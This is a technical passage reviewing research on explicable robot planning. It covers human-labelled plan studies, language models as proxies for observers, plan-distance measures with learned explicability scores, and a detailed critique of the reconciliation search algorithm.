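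The researchers prepared and labelled plans by hand for 23 problems with three-block towers, then swapped the names of the blocks to produce about 15,000 training examples. The swaps trained the CRF to ignore block names, but the examples still contained only 23 different plans. The eight test problems included towers of four and five blocks, so the CRF was tested on plans longer than any in its training set.

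Zhang and colleagues recorded the robot carrying out two plans for each test problem, one from FF-EXPD and one from an optimal planner. Thirteen people recruited on campus watched all 16 videos. The only task label was "building tower", so in practice they decided for each action whether it helped build the tower. After each video, they rated how comprehensible the plan was, from 1 to 10.

| | Optimal plans | FF-EXPD plans |
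|---|---|---|
| Share of actions with a label | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Mean explicability score per plan | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Mean rating out of 10 | 6.92 | 9.65 |

The differences in score and rating were both significant (p < 0.001). More than one in five actions in the optimal plans were uninterpretable to people, compared with about one in 37 in the FF-EXPD plans.

The ratings were a check on whether the score, a share of labelled actions, reflected how people felt about a plan as a whole. Zhang and colleagues measured the agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when measures rise and fall together perfectly. It was 0.78 for the FF-EXPD plans and 0.67 for the optimal ones. If both measures have the same spread, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.64 and 0.50, so the score reflects only part of people's overall impression. Some of the agreement may come from the procedure, because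 the same person rated the plan right after labelling its actions.

Zhang and colleagues chose eight problems where a plan was likely to puzzle people, just as they had kept only the low-scoring plans in the rover simulation. This is a sensible way to test whether FF-EXPD can repair a puzzling plan, and it evidently can. But it does not show how much an observer would gain over a normal working day, when many optimal plans already look sensible. In the training set, only 4 of the 23 problems had a plan more explicable than the optimal one. If that proportion held in practice and FF-EXPD improved only those problems, by the same 19.5 percentage points as in the test, the average gain would be about 3.4 points.

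The selection in the rover simulation relied on predicted scores that could be far off, so some of FF's plans were probably included because the CRF had underrated them. The selection also affects the cost figures. FF-EXPD may have little reason to lengthen an ordinary plan that already looks fine, so the average extra cost over all problems could be lower than 6.5%.

Neither experiment measures the trade-off between explicability and optimality with people. The rover simulation reports plan lengths but uses artificial labels. The block-tower study uses labels from people, but it doesn't report plan costs.

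### Language models as stand-ins for observers

Labelling plans takes time, and people have to do it again for every new setting. The later method, which predicts the score by regression on plan distances, has the same problem. A language model could do the labelling instead, or it could stand in for the observer while the robot plans. The robot's program would describe a plan in words and prompt the model to predict whether the person watching would find it explicable.

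In *Preference Proxies*, Verma and colleagues put this kind of question to eight OpenAI models, using the rover's plan as one of three tests. They asked whether a human manager would understand the moves from cell 4 to cell 1 and back. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and one older model gave the expected answer with a correct reason. However, the prompt named the suspicious moves, so the models did not have to find them in a complete plan, which is harder.

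GPT-4 did worse on a search-and-rescue test. A heavy medical kit lay near the human commander, and a lighter one lay across the hall. The commander saw the building from above and could not tell which kit was heavier, so the expected choice was the nearer one. GPT-4 chose the other kit, partly because the prompt had mentioned that it was lighter, even though GPT-4 was supposed to answer for someone who did not know the weights. A model that does this is of little use as a stand-in for the observer, because it will judge plans explicable for reasons that the real observer cannot see.

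The same researchers, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), examined this weakness more closely a year later in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote 20 short descriptions of robots at work and asked GPT-4 whether the observer in each would find the behaviour explicable, legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. They also gave the descriptions to 100 people. GPT-4's answers resembled the human ones, and people mostly agreed with its explanations.

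GPT-4's answers no longer resembled people's after small changes to the descriptions. When the researchers added that the observer could not see the robot and offered "can't say" as a possible answer, GPT-4 got only 1 of the 20 right. By comparison, when they showed 20 participants a blurred video of a robot in one of the situations, 75% chose "can't say". GPT-4 also did worse when the description contained an irrelevant detail, such as a label on the robot. In another test, it switched between "yes" and "no" when asked the same question ten times. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had set the randomness of its answers to the maximum.

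The human answers also raise a problem for explicable planning. On the questions about explicability, only 30% to 60% of people gave the answer the researchers considered correct, depending on the setting. In one setting, a robot called Fetch tucks in its arms and crouches before it moves, which researchers often use as an example of an inexplicable action. Of the 20 people who read about it, 70% found the plan explicable, but when a follow-up question told them it was inexplicable, 85% picked the intended reason. People can apparently identify the odd action and still find the plan explicable. A language model that has learned the experts' view of explicability may therefore disagree with most of the people who watch the robot.

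*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgements of surprise with people's. Such judgements are close to judgements of explicability. GPT-4 rated short descriptions of robot behaviour, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's average ratings. But people are sometimes more or less surprised by an action when a robot performs it than when a human does. GPT-4's ratings almost entirely failed to reflect these differences, with a correlation of 0.03. It may have been rating how unusual the behaviour was in general, whereas an observer's model concerns what a person expects of a robot.

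GPT-4 also performed poorly on video, describing only half of the clips correctly. When a robot took an inefficient path, GPT-4's description included the arrival but omitted the detour. This matters more for labelling recordings of robots than for planning, because the planner already has the plan as a list of actions and can turn it into text.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models are good at naming what a robot is doing. In *Physical Words* (2026), labels from a GPT model matched human labels in 95% of 500 examples. Most errors involved ambiguous or incidental movements. For example, the model could label idle finger-tapping as a click, even though there was no button. A program that labels actions for explicability has to avoid this mistake in particular, because a movement without a recognisable purpose should get no label.

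Another labelling method, in *I See What You Want* (2026), is closer to what Zhang and colleagues asked of people. GPT-5.6 Sol groups a robot's actions by the mission they serve, and human reviewers check about half of the recordings. Any action that does not fit into a group becomes its own mission, so every action ends up with a purpose and there is no equivalent of an empty label. A program trained on this data can therefore learn to recognise an action's purpose, but not to detect that an action has none.

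Recognising people's purposes in video is also still difficult. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) reports a test in which programs had to mark where each action began and ended in 100 videos of people and describe what the person was trying to do. On a combined measure of accuracy, GPT-6 Astra scored 29.7% and FLORA, a specialised system, scored 37.4%.

Current models can closely match human judges when the grading standard is clear. In *R³* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the majority of three people on 93 of 100 gradings of a robot model's responses, while each person agreed with that majority on 94.7 on average. Strangeness is harder for models to judge. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), language models' ratings of people's interactions with robots were valid for engagement but not for strangeness.

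Language models have also done poorly on false beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ToMATO, a 2025 benchmark on which even strong models did worse than people, particularly when a character believed something untrue. People watching a robot often hold false beliefs too. None of these newer tests repeats the one GPT-4 failed, in which the model had to keep its own information separate from the observer's, so it is unclear whether current models would pass it. Until they are tested on it, it would be safer to have a language model draft the labels and people check them, especially where the model has assigned a purpose to an action that might not have one.

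Some researchers still train a predictor on people's own judgements, as Zhang and colleagues did. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) presents a model that predicts how competent a moving robot seems and how clear its intentions are, and it did so better than the best previous method. The researchers also used the model to find alternative behaviours for robots that seemed incompetent, which raised perceived competence by 83%.

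## Learning an explicability score from distances between plans

Zhang and colleagues had no model of the observer and learned people's labels directly. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the robot has such a model, written in the same form as its own, so it can compute the plans the observer expects. The robot then needs a measure of distance from those plans that agrees with people's judgements. The weighted sum can use the difference in cost under the observer's model, but Sreedharan and colleagues note that this requires the observer's exact cost function and assumes that people care only about cost. Kulkarni and colleagues instead compute three distances that do not depend on cost, ask people to score a sample of plans, and train a program to predict the scores from the distances.

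### Comparing actions, causal links and states

Srivastava, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed these distances in *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans* (2007), for planners that must return several plans that really differ. In *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011), Nguyen, Do and colleagues used them to offer a choice of plans to users whose preferences are unknown. They assumed that a user is less likely to value two plans equally if the plans differ in their actions, their states or the way one action prepares for another. Kulkarni and colleagues added the hypothesis that the same differences indicate how odd a plan looks.

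Action distance compares which actions the two plans contain. If A(π) is the set of actions in plan π, and vertical bars count the members of a set, then

δ_A(π, π′) = 1 − |A(π) ∩ A(π′)| / |A(π) ∪ A(π′)|.

The fraction is the number of actions the plans share divided by the number that appear in either plan. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, one plan consists of actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ and another of a₁, a₂ and a₄. They share two actions out of four, so their distance is 0.5. Sets have no order or repeated elements, so a car that flashes its indicator ten times has the same action set as one that flashes it once.

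Causal-link distance uses the same formula with sets of causal links:

δ_C(π, π′) = 1 − |C(π) ∩ C(π′)| / |C(π) ∪ C(π′)|.

A causal link consists of an action, a fact that it makes true, and a later action that needs this fact. For example, picking up a cup makes it possible to put the cup down. Kulkarni and colleagues define causal links only between consecutive actions. Taken literally, their definition would miss this link if the robot drives to a table in between. Nguyen and colleagues' definition does not require the actions to be consecutive.

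State-sequence distance compares the situations the robot passes through, step by step. Suppose that the longer plan has n actions and the shorter one n′, and let s_k and s′_k be the states after step k. The distance is

δ_S(π, π′) = (1/n) · [d(s₁, s′₁) + … + d(s_n′, s′_n′) + (n − n′)],

where d(s, s′) = 1 − |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′| is the share of facts on which two states differ. Each step that has no counterpart in the shorter plan adds the maximum of 1. All three distances run from 0 to 1.

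A lane change shows how much the choice of distance matters. In Kulkarni and colleagues' car simulation, changing lanes takes three consecutive sideways moves. The observer expects the car to signal before moving over, but it moves over first and then signals. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0, although most drivers would say the car signalled too late. In the table, position 0 is the old lane and position 3 the new one, and each state records only the position and the signal.

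| After step | Expected plan | Robot's plan | Distance between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position 0, signal on | Position 1, signal off | 1 |
| 2 | Position 1, signal on | Position 2, signal off | 1 |
| 3 | Position 2, signal on | Position 3, signal off | 1 |
| 4 | Position 3, signal on | Position 3, signal on | 0 |

The state-sequence distance is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. The causal-link distance falls in between. If the observer's model requires the signal to be on before the first sideways move, the expected plan has three links between its actions: from the signal to the first move, from the first move to the second, and from the second to the third. The robot's plan has only the last two, so the distance is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

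The figure of 0.75 depends on how many other facts the states include. If each state also lists eight facts that never change, such as the positions of parked cars, the two states after step 1 share 8 of 12 facts and differ by 1/3 instead of 1. The whole distance drops to 0.25, though the car behaves as before. A designer can therefore make every plan look closer to the expected one by adding detail to the model.

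State-sequence distance is also sensitive to timing. For example, a robot might be expected to advance one cell at a time through cells 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it pauses for one step at the end, the first four states match and the distance is 1/5. If it pauses at the start, it is one cell behind at every comparison and the distance is 1, the same as for a plan with nothing in common with the expected one. Nguyen and colleagues also give a version of the formula that treats the shorter plan as resting in its final state. This reduces the distances to 0 for the late pause and 0.8 for the early one, so the early pause remains a problem. Comparing causal links avoids this problem because they connect actions by purpose, not by position in the plan.

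Later work on diverse planning criticised all three distances for comparing the form of plans instead of their meaning. *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* points out that plans with different forms can mean the same thing, and proposes comparing plans by the landmarks they satisfy. A landmark is something that every plan must achieve, possibly in one of several ways. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) suggests comparing the order in which plans reach their subgoals and how flexible that order is. Both proposals are meant for producing varied plans, and neither tests how odd a plan looks to an observer. But the criticism also applies to explicability, because people care about the order of signalling and turning, and usually not about whether a robot lays out the cups or the plates first. Action distance ignores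 both differences in order, while state-sequence distance counts both.

### Choosing which expected plan to compare with

The observer's model often has several optimal plans. For each robot plan, Kulkarni and colleagues add up the three distances to every expected plan and choose the one with the smallest total. (Their formula also takes a norm of the sum, which does not change which plan is nearest.) The three distances to that plan then describe the robot's plan:

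Δ = (δ_A, δ_C, δ_S).

This handles many harmless differences in order. If laying out the cups first and laying out the plates first have the same cost in the observer's model, both orders are expected plans, and the robot's plan is at distance 0 from one of them. This approach fails when one order has a slightly lower cost in that model, because the other is then not optimal and is left out of the set, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

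Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the nearest plan is a stand-in for the plan a person has in mind, which is unknown. A score learned from distances to the nearest plan can therefore only approximate that person's comparison. Using the nearest plan also favours the robot, because it always gives the most favourable comparison. For example, a passenger who expected the car to take the left lane may be puzzled when it takes the right lane, even if both routes are optimal in the passenger's model.

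Adding up the distances weights them equally, but people may not. Suppose one expected plan is at distances (0, 0.3, 0.7) from the robot's plan and another is at (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), where the third number is the state-sequence distance. The totals are 1.0 and 1.2, so the procedure picks the first plan. An early linear formula that Kulkarni and colleagues fitted to people's scores gives state-sequence distance by far the largest weight, so it would predict an explicability score of 0.47 from the first comparison and 0.88 from the second. This invented example shows that the plan with the smallest total distance may not be the one that best accounts for people's scores.

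### Writing down what drivers expect

Kulkarni and colleagues built the observer's model for the car from a questionnaire. They asked 20 licensed drivers eight questions about how an autonomous car should behave, for example whether it should signal before changing lanes, slow down for an obstacle ahead, or move over when an emergency vehicle is parked on the rightmost lane. They left out two questions that divided the drivers and used the majority answer to each of the others in the model.

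The robot's model, by contrast, allows bad driving, such as overtaking on the wrong side, turning without a signal and driving below the speed limit in a passing lane. The two models record the same facts about the road, but their actions differ in conditions, effects and costs, and some actions exist in only one of them. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore specified which actions in one model correspond to which in the other. Without this step, the action distance would count one manoeuvre with two names as two different actions.

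Of the 20 drivers, four disagreed that the car should always keep to the centre of its lane except when changing lanes, five disagreed that it should slow down when it swerves off the centre, and three disagreed that it should slow down for an obstacle. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 8 and 15 drivers agreed with the majority on all three questions, so the observer's model may not describe the full expectations of even half the drivers it was based on.

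In an early version of the study, Kulkarni and colleagues checked the model against the labels people gave to individual actions and found a match of about 72.3%, which they considered a good approximation. The match is hard to judge because they do not report alongside it how often people called an action explicable. If people had called 72% of the actions explicable, a rule that called every action explicable would have done about as well.

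The second setting was a robot that carries parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. A cup may tip over and spill onto a device, so in the explicable plan the robot makes separate trips. An expert wrote the observer's model for this setting. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that this is reasonable in households and factories, where there are clear norms for how to do a task. Chakraborti and colleagues were less confident about household tasks, as their example of clearing a kitchen shows. Driving is probably an easier case than households or factories, because all drivers have had to learn roughly the same rules.

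### Predicting people's scores

Kulkarni and colleagues trained the predictor on plans that people had scored. The score was again the share of explicable actions, but people marked each action 1 or 0 and did not have to name the task it served.

For the car, they generated 40 plans for 16 problems, including both sensible and odd behaviour. Twenty drivers scored eight plans each, with four people judging each plan. That should give 160 ratings, but the final version of the study reports 159. In the early version, the same people also answered the questionnaire, so the task was to predict the scores of people who had helped define the expected plans, which is easier than predicting strangers' scores.

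The size of the delivery training set is less clear. Kulkarni and colleagues describe two raters and 20 plans "for each of" 13 problems, but only 40 training samples. Twenty plans per problem would make 260 plans, or 520 ratings if both people rated every plan. The total of 40 would make sense if there were only 20 plans altogether and both people rated each one, in which case some problems contributed only one plan.

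The predictor is a regression function f that turns the three distances into a score:

predicted score = f(δ_A, δ_C, δ_S).

Kulkarni and colleagues call this function "explicability distance", although a higher value means a more explicable plan. They later use this learned explicability score to guide their search.

The usual measure of fit is R², which compares the errors of the predictions with the errors from always guessing the average score. With y for a real score, ŷ for the predicted one and ȳ for the average,

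R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The early version of the study reports how well straight-line formulas fitted the car ratings. The middle columns below follow from the published coefficients, and the last column gives what Kulkarni and colleagues call accuracy, presumably R² as a percentage.

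| Distances in the formula | Predicted score when they are 0 | Predicted score when they are 1 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.72 | 0.39 | 10.1% |
| Causal-link | 0.73 | 0.50 | 7.1% |
| State-sequence | 0.92 | 0.40 | 27.5% |
| All three | 0.93 | 0.45 | 28.0% |

Scores fall as each distance grows, as the hypothesis predicts. But state-sequence distance accounts for nearly all of the fit, and adding the other two distances improves it by only half a percentage point. In the combined formula, the coefficient for action distance is positive (0.207), so when the other two distances are fixed, the formula predicts a higher score for a plan whose actions differ more from the expected ones. People probably don't reason this way. The three distances tend to rise together, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a regression.

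Kulkarni and colleagues concluded that the relationship was not linear and used random forests instead. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the plans into groups by a series of thresholds, such as whether the state-sequence distance is above 0.4, and predicts each group's average score. The forest can therefore represent a score that stays high for small differences and then drops suddenly, which is plausible for human judgements. The early version of the paper reports an R² of 0.87 for the car. In the final version, which compares four regression methods, the random forest reached 0.90 for the car and 0.75 for the delivery robot.

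### How well the score might work on new plans

The score may have jumped from 0.28 to 0.87 because the relationship is curved, or because the forest memorised the plans it was trained on. Random forests can fit their training data closely even when there is little to learn, so researchers normally measure R² on held-out examples. Kulkarni and colleagues report the value after training but do not say whether they held out any plans.

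A fair test would hold back every rating of a plan, and preferably every plan for the same problem, since those plans share their expected plans. Holding back random ratings would not have been enough, because all the ratings of a plan come with the same three distances, so the 159 car ratings contain at most 40 different inputs. If the researchers had set aside a random fifth of the ratings for testing, about 99% of those would still have had at least one of the three other ratings of the same plan in the training data, and the forest could have used it to predict the held-back rating roughly.

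Differences between ratings of the same plan also limit R². If four drivers score a plan differently, the forest can give only one prediction for it, and the best one is the average of their scores. Suppose the plans' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and individual ratings vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so even a forest that predicted every average exactly would reach an R² of only 0.04/0.05 = 0.80. Reaching 0.90 would require a standard deviation of individual ratings below about 0.067, which is less than one action's share of the score in a ten-action plan.

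If Kulkarni and colleagues computed the 0.90 over individual ratings, the drivers must have agreed closely about the plans despite disagreeing on the questionnaire. That is possible, since the plans may rarely have involved the points in dispute. If the researchers averaged the ratings for each plan first, disagreement between drivers would no longer limit the result, but it would be based on only 40 numbers, or about 20 for the delivery robot.

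On either reading, a high R² shows that the three distances contain enough information to tell most of the rated plans apart. It is weak evidence about unrated plans, which make up nearly all the plans a search examines. People's ratings of the finished plans are a more direct test, but they cover only the few plans the search selects.

A single predicted score also doesn't show whether observers disagree. A prediction of 0.9 for a ten-action plan could mean that everyone finds one action odd, or that half the people accept the whole plan and the other half object to two actions. In a car, those two actions might make a passenger reach for the brake. Leaving the questions that divide people out of the observer's model has a similar effect, because the model then has no rule for the behaviour they disagree about.

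## Reconciliation search: looking for more explicable plans under a cost limit

Kulkarni and colleagues trained their score to guide a planner while it builds a plan, as well as to rank finished plans. Their method, reconciliation search, modifies Fast Downward, a general-purpose planner that Helmert described in 2006. It takes both models, the start, the goal, the learned explicability score and a cost limit, and returns a set of plans. The search is greedy: it always extends the partial plan with the best current score.

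### The algorithm step by step

*Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues, 2016) prints the algorithm in full. In words, it runs as follows:

1. Begin with an empty set of plans, an empty closed list and an open list that holds only the starting state. Give that state a cost of 0 and a score of infinity. The infinite score is a placeholder, since there is nothing yet to score.
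2. Take the entry with the highest score off the open list. Call its state n.
3. If the goal holds in n, add the plan that led there to the set.
4. Put n on the closed list.
5. Generate every state v that one action can reach from n. If v is not on the closed list, and the cost of reaching it is within the limit, add it to the open list with its cost and score.
6. If v is already on the closed list, compare its new score with the score of n. If v scores higher, move v from the closed list back to the open list.
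7. Repeat from step 2 until the open list is empty, then return the set.

The search is an anytime algorithm because it continues after step 3. Later plans can score worse than earlier ones, as happened in an early version of the study, so only the incumbent improves steadily. Sreedharan and colleagues write that the search restarts from the initial state after finding a solution, but their pseudocode instead continues with the open list.

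The score of v covers only the actions up to v, whereas the heuristics in A* and FF-EXPD estimate what comes next. The planner compares the robot's actions so far with a partial plan from the observer's model and passes the three distances to the random forest. Kulkarni and colleagues trained the forest on complete plans, so its predictions for the first one or two actions are less certain.

Sreedharan and colleagues mention that the partial plan from the observer's model can be the beginning of an expected plan, an optimal route to v or any valid route to v. Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from the room on the left but first drives straight to the room on the right. The optimal route to the right-hand room is that same drive, so comparing the two gives a distance of 0, although an observer who knows about the parcel would already be puzzled. Comparing the drive with the beginning of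 an expected plan would expose the mistake. However, the robot may be in a state that no expected plan passes through, and then the planner has to decide which part of the expected plan to use.

Sreedharan and colleagues also redefine h as a distance, where lower is better, but their pseudocode still picks the entry with the highest h. A search that followed both would prefer the least explicable plans.

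### Cost as a limit instead of a price

Kulkarni and colleagues define an explicable plan as one that minimises the sum of its cost and its difference from the expected plan. The search instead ranks plans within the cost limit by score alone, ignoring differences in their cost.

For example, suppose the cost limit is 20 and the search finds one plan with a cost of 10 and a score of 0.90, and another with a cost of 20 and a score of 0.91. A robot that picks the most explicable plan will choose the second, which doubles the cost to raise the score by 0.01. If the robot used the weighted sum instead, with 1 minus the score as the distance, it would choose the second plan only if α were above 10/0.01 = 1,000.

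A limit is easier to set, because a designer can more easily say that a delivery may take at most 20 minutes than decide how many extra minutes a unit of explicability is worth. The planner could also compute the weighted sum for every plan in the returned set and choose the lowest, but this works only if the set contains the plan with the lowest sum overall.

The search compares only the cost so far, g, with the limit, not f = g + h. With a limit of 10, it keeps a partial plan that has cost 9 even if the remaining actions must cost at least 4.

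### Why the score rises and falls

The examples from here on use the real share of explicable actions, which the learned score is meant to predict. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a car that has to park in a space on its left. It turns left, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator. (This assumes that the goal requires the light to be on; otherwise the plan could end once the car had parked.) The turn and the parking make sense to other drivers, but the signal comes too late to help them. The share is 1/1 after the first action, 2/2 after the second and 2/3 after the third.

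Adding an explicable action to a plan changes its score from k/m to (k + 1)/(m + 1), which is higher unless the score was already 1. Adding an inexplicable action changes it to k/(m + 1), which is lower unless the score was already 0. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore call the score non-monotonic, and they note that the learned score behaves the same way.

Their example of a robot on a grid shows this for one of the distances. Some cells have glass floors, which are costly for the robot to cross. The observer does not know this and expects a direct route of four moves. The robot goes around the glass in six moves, three of which also appear in the expected plan. The table compares the robot's moves so far with the same number of expected moves, or with all four after the expected plan ends.

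| Moves so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action distance | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

If a search scored the robot's route by this distance after four moves, the score would be poor, but the route then rejoins the expected one and ends up much closer to it.

A greedy search can therefore start with the wrong plan. Suppose that the open list holds one partial plan with a score of 2/2 and another with 1/2. The search extends the first, but its only continuation consists of two inexplicable actions, so its score falls to 2/3 and then to 2/4, which ties it with the second. If the search takes the completed plan first, it reports a plan in which half the actions are inexplicable. Stopping there would miss the other plan, which needs four more actions, all of them explicable, and would end at 5/6, or about 0.83.

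A search can safely stop at its first complete result if scores never rise. *Best-First Beam Search* (2020), which applies to programs that generate text, relies on a score to which each new word adds zero or a negative number, so a sentence never scores higher than its beginning. When a complete sentence has the highest score on the list, no unfinished one can overtake it. Here, by contrast, 1/2 overtook 2/4.

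In *Max Is More than Min*, Stern, Kiesel and colleagues (2014) found the same difficulty in problems where each step earns a reward and the aim is to maximize the total. An unfinished route with a small reward may still lead to a large one, so the search cannot stop at the first goal. Without information about future rewards, it has to explore the whole search space.

### Two routes to the same state

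A* can discard the higher-cost of two routes to the same state because the other route will still cost less whatever the robot does next. With shares, the order can change, even when the same actions follow both routes. The table below compares two routes to the same state, each followed by the same four actions.

| | Shorter route | Longer route |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the shared state | 2/2 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
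| After four inexplicable actions | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| After four explicable actions | 6/6 = 1.00 | 7/8 = 0.88 |

The shorter route scores better at the shared state but ends up with the lower score if the rest of the plan is inexplicable. Each later action counts for more in a short plan than in a long one, so four inexplicable actions lower the shorter route's score more. A planner that keeps only one of the routes therefore needs the rest of the plan to choose the right one.

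It can still discard some routes safely. If a route has k explicable and u inexplicable actions, and the rest of the plan adds j explicable and i inexplicable ones, the final score is

(k + j) / [(k + j) + (u + i)].

This rises with k and falls with u. A route is therefore never worse than another if it has at least as many explicable actions, no more inexplicable ones and no higher cost. The longer route in the table has more of both kinds of action, so neither route passes this test against the other, and the planner should keep both.

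The test also assumes that people will judge the later actions the same way whichever route the robot took. The rover's fourth step shows that they may not, because moving to cell 4 was odd only to someone who had just seen the rover leave it.

*Shortest Paths with Ordinal Weights* (2018) reports a similar result for routes whose steps have ordered categories instead of numerical costs. A route that looks worse at an intermediate point may begin one of the best complete routes, so the algorithm cannot delete it before reaching the destination.

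Forbidding loops creates another problem, because the route already taken limits where the robot can go next. Stern and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of finding the longest route through a small network without visiting any point twice. The longest route from the start to the goal passes through point a and has a length of 4. The longest route from the start to a has a length of 6, but it passes through the goal, so it can't be extended to end at the goal without visiting the goal twice. Two routes to the same state can likewise have different loop-free continuations, even if their scores and costs are identical.

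### The test for reopening a state

Step 6 of reconciliation search, which decides whether to reconsider a state on the closed list, makes the wrong comparison. It compares the new score of v with the score of n, the state just before it. This shows whether the last action raised the score, but not whether the new route to v is better than the old one. When Hansen and Zhou reopen a state in anytime A*, they compare the new cost of reaching it with the old cost.

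The following example shows how the rule can lose the better of two plans that end in the same goal state. Every action costs 1, and the cost limit is 6.

| Actions so far | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/4 (goal) | 3/4 |
| 5 | | 4/5 |
| 6 | | 4/6 (goal) |

The search follows the first plan to the end because that plan's score stays above 0, the score of the second plan's opening action. It records the plan with a score of 0.5 and puts the goal state on the closed list. It then follows the second plan, whose score rises to 4/5, or 0.8, before the last action. That action leads to the goal state with a score of 4/6, or about 0.67, which is better than the first plan's 0.5. But step 6 compares 0.67 with the 0.8 from one action earlier and rejects the plan, so the search ends with only the worse plan.

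Comparing the new and old scores of the goal state would have kept this plan, but the planner would still discard the longer route in the previous table in favor of the shorter one at the state they share. A planner that needs to find the best plan has to keep every route that might still lead to it.

Step 6 also has no cost test. If the limit is 10 and a new route reaches a state on the closed list at a cost of 11, the search can put the state back on the open list. If that state satisfies the goal, a plan over the limit enters the set.

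The same comparison appears in the full paper, the 2019 abstract and the later book, so it is probably not a misprint. The faults described here follow from the printed algorithm, and the program that Kulkarni and colleagues ran may have worked differently.

### Are all loop-free plans really generated?

Kulkarni and colleagues state that the search "generates all valid loopless candidate plans up to a given cost bound". A loopless plan never visits the same state twice. If neither plan in the example above repeats a state, the example contradicts this claim, because the second plan costs exactly 6 and the search never adds it to the set.

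The printed algorithm can also produce plans with loops. Suppose a robot's plan scores 1/2 and the robot can wait in a way that people find sensible. Waiting leaves the robot in the same state, which step 4 has just put on the closed list. But the score rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so step 6 reopens the state. Waiting again raises the score to 3/4, then to 4/5, and so on. Without a cost test, the search could keep adding waits forever.

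von Tschammer, Mattmüller and Speck (2022), in *Loopless Top-K Planning*, describe a method that does generate the loop-free plans, in order of cost. Their planner does not filter out states just because it has already expanded them. When it reconstructs a plan, it keeps a record of the states on that particular route and refuses to return to any of them. Two routes can share a state, but neither can contain it twice. The researchers prove that the method returns only loop-free plans and finds as many of the cheapest ones as the user asks for, or all of them if there are fewer.

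They also tried the simpler approach of generating all plans and throwing away those with loops. On 2,262 planning tasks, it solved substantially fewer than the new method whenever the user wanted more than one plan. It can also fail to finish, because zero-cost actions can create infinitely many plans with the same cost. For example, in a standard elevator problem, a passenger can get in and out any number of times without adding to the plan's cost.

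With a method like this, a planner could list all loop-free plans up to the cost limit, score each one and pick the best. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) adds a way to certify that such a list is complete, using a version of the task that forbids loops. But a complete list may be far too long. Stern and colleagues point out that even in an empty grid, the number of loop-free routes between opposite corners grows exponentially with the grid's side length. The list also starts with the lowest-cost plans, which may be the most puzzling, so this approach is less useful than reconciliation search if the robot has to act early.

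### Longer plans with better scores

Waiting is one example of a more general weakness in scoring a plan by the share of its actions that are explicable. A plan with four actions, one of them odd, scores 3/4. Adding four harmless actions raises the score to 7/8, but it makes the robot slower and leaves the odd action just as puzzling. Forbidding loops does not prevent this, because the robot can do four different harmless things instead of waiting four times.

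Zhang and colleagues thought that people would mark pointless actions as inexplicable. That is likely if the robot waits ten times in a row, but less likely if it wipes a table on its way through a kitchen. The cost limit restricts pointless actions only if they have a nonzero cost.

The learned score gives some protection, because extra actions usually increase the distance from the expected plan. If the robot follows an expected plan of four different actions and then waits ten times, the action distance is only 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, since repeated waiting counts once. The state-sequence distance is 10/14, or about 0.71, because ten of the 14 steps have no counterpart. A forest that has learned to penalise this distance would predict a low score. If people accepted the waiting, that prediction would be lower than the real share, but the mismatch might be useful.

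A planner could instead minimise the number of inexplicable actions. Padding a plan would then bring no benefit, and the count could never fall as the plan grew. A search that always extended the partial plan with the fewest inexplicable actions could stop at its first complete plan, as long as it had not already discarded a better one. The drawback is that two inexplicable actions would count the same in a plan of four actions as in a plan of forty.

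### What the search can guarantee

Unlike anytime A*, reconciliation search has no error bound. If its best plan scores 0.7, the best possible plan might score anything from 0.7 to 1, and searching for another hour may not narrow this range. A plan that scores 1 must be the best, since no plan can score higher. Otherwise, the search must exhaust every possibility within the limit to prove that its plan is the best, and the printed version cannot prove this even then because it discards some plans.

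For the share of explicable actions, a better guarantee is possible. Suppose that k of the m actions so far are explicable and that at most r more actions can follow. If the rest of the plan has t actions, where t is at most r, the best case is that all of them are explicable. The final score is then

(k + t)/(m + t) = 1 − (m − k)/(m + t).

The number of inexplicable actions, m − k, is fixed. A larger t spreads them over a longer plan, so the score is highest when t = r. No completion can therefore score more than

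(k + r)/(m + r).

If every action costs at least c, the cost limit is L and the robot has already spent g, then r is (L − g)/c, rounded down. If some actions are free, the cost limit doesn't cap the number of actions. For loop-free plans, the planner can then use the number of states as a bound, because a plan that never repeats a state has fewer actions than there are states. But that number is usually so large that the bound is almost useless.

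In the greedy example, the search had found a plan with a score of 2/4, and a partial plan with a score of 1/2 was still on the open list. If every action costs 1 and the limit is 6, then r = 4 and the partial plan can reach at most (1 + 4)/(2 + 4) = 5/6. If nothing else were on the list, the user would know that the current plan's score was at most 5/6 − 1/2, or about 0.33, below the best possible score. The search could also discard any partial plan whose bound was no higher than the current plan's score, and stop when the list was empty.

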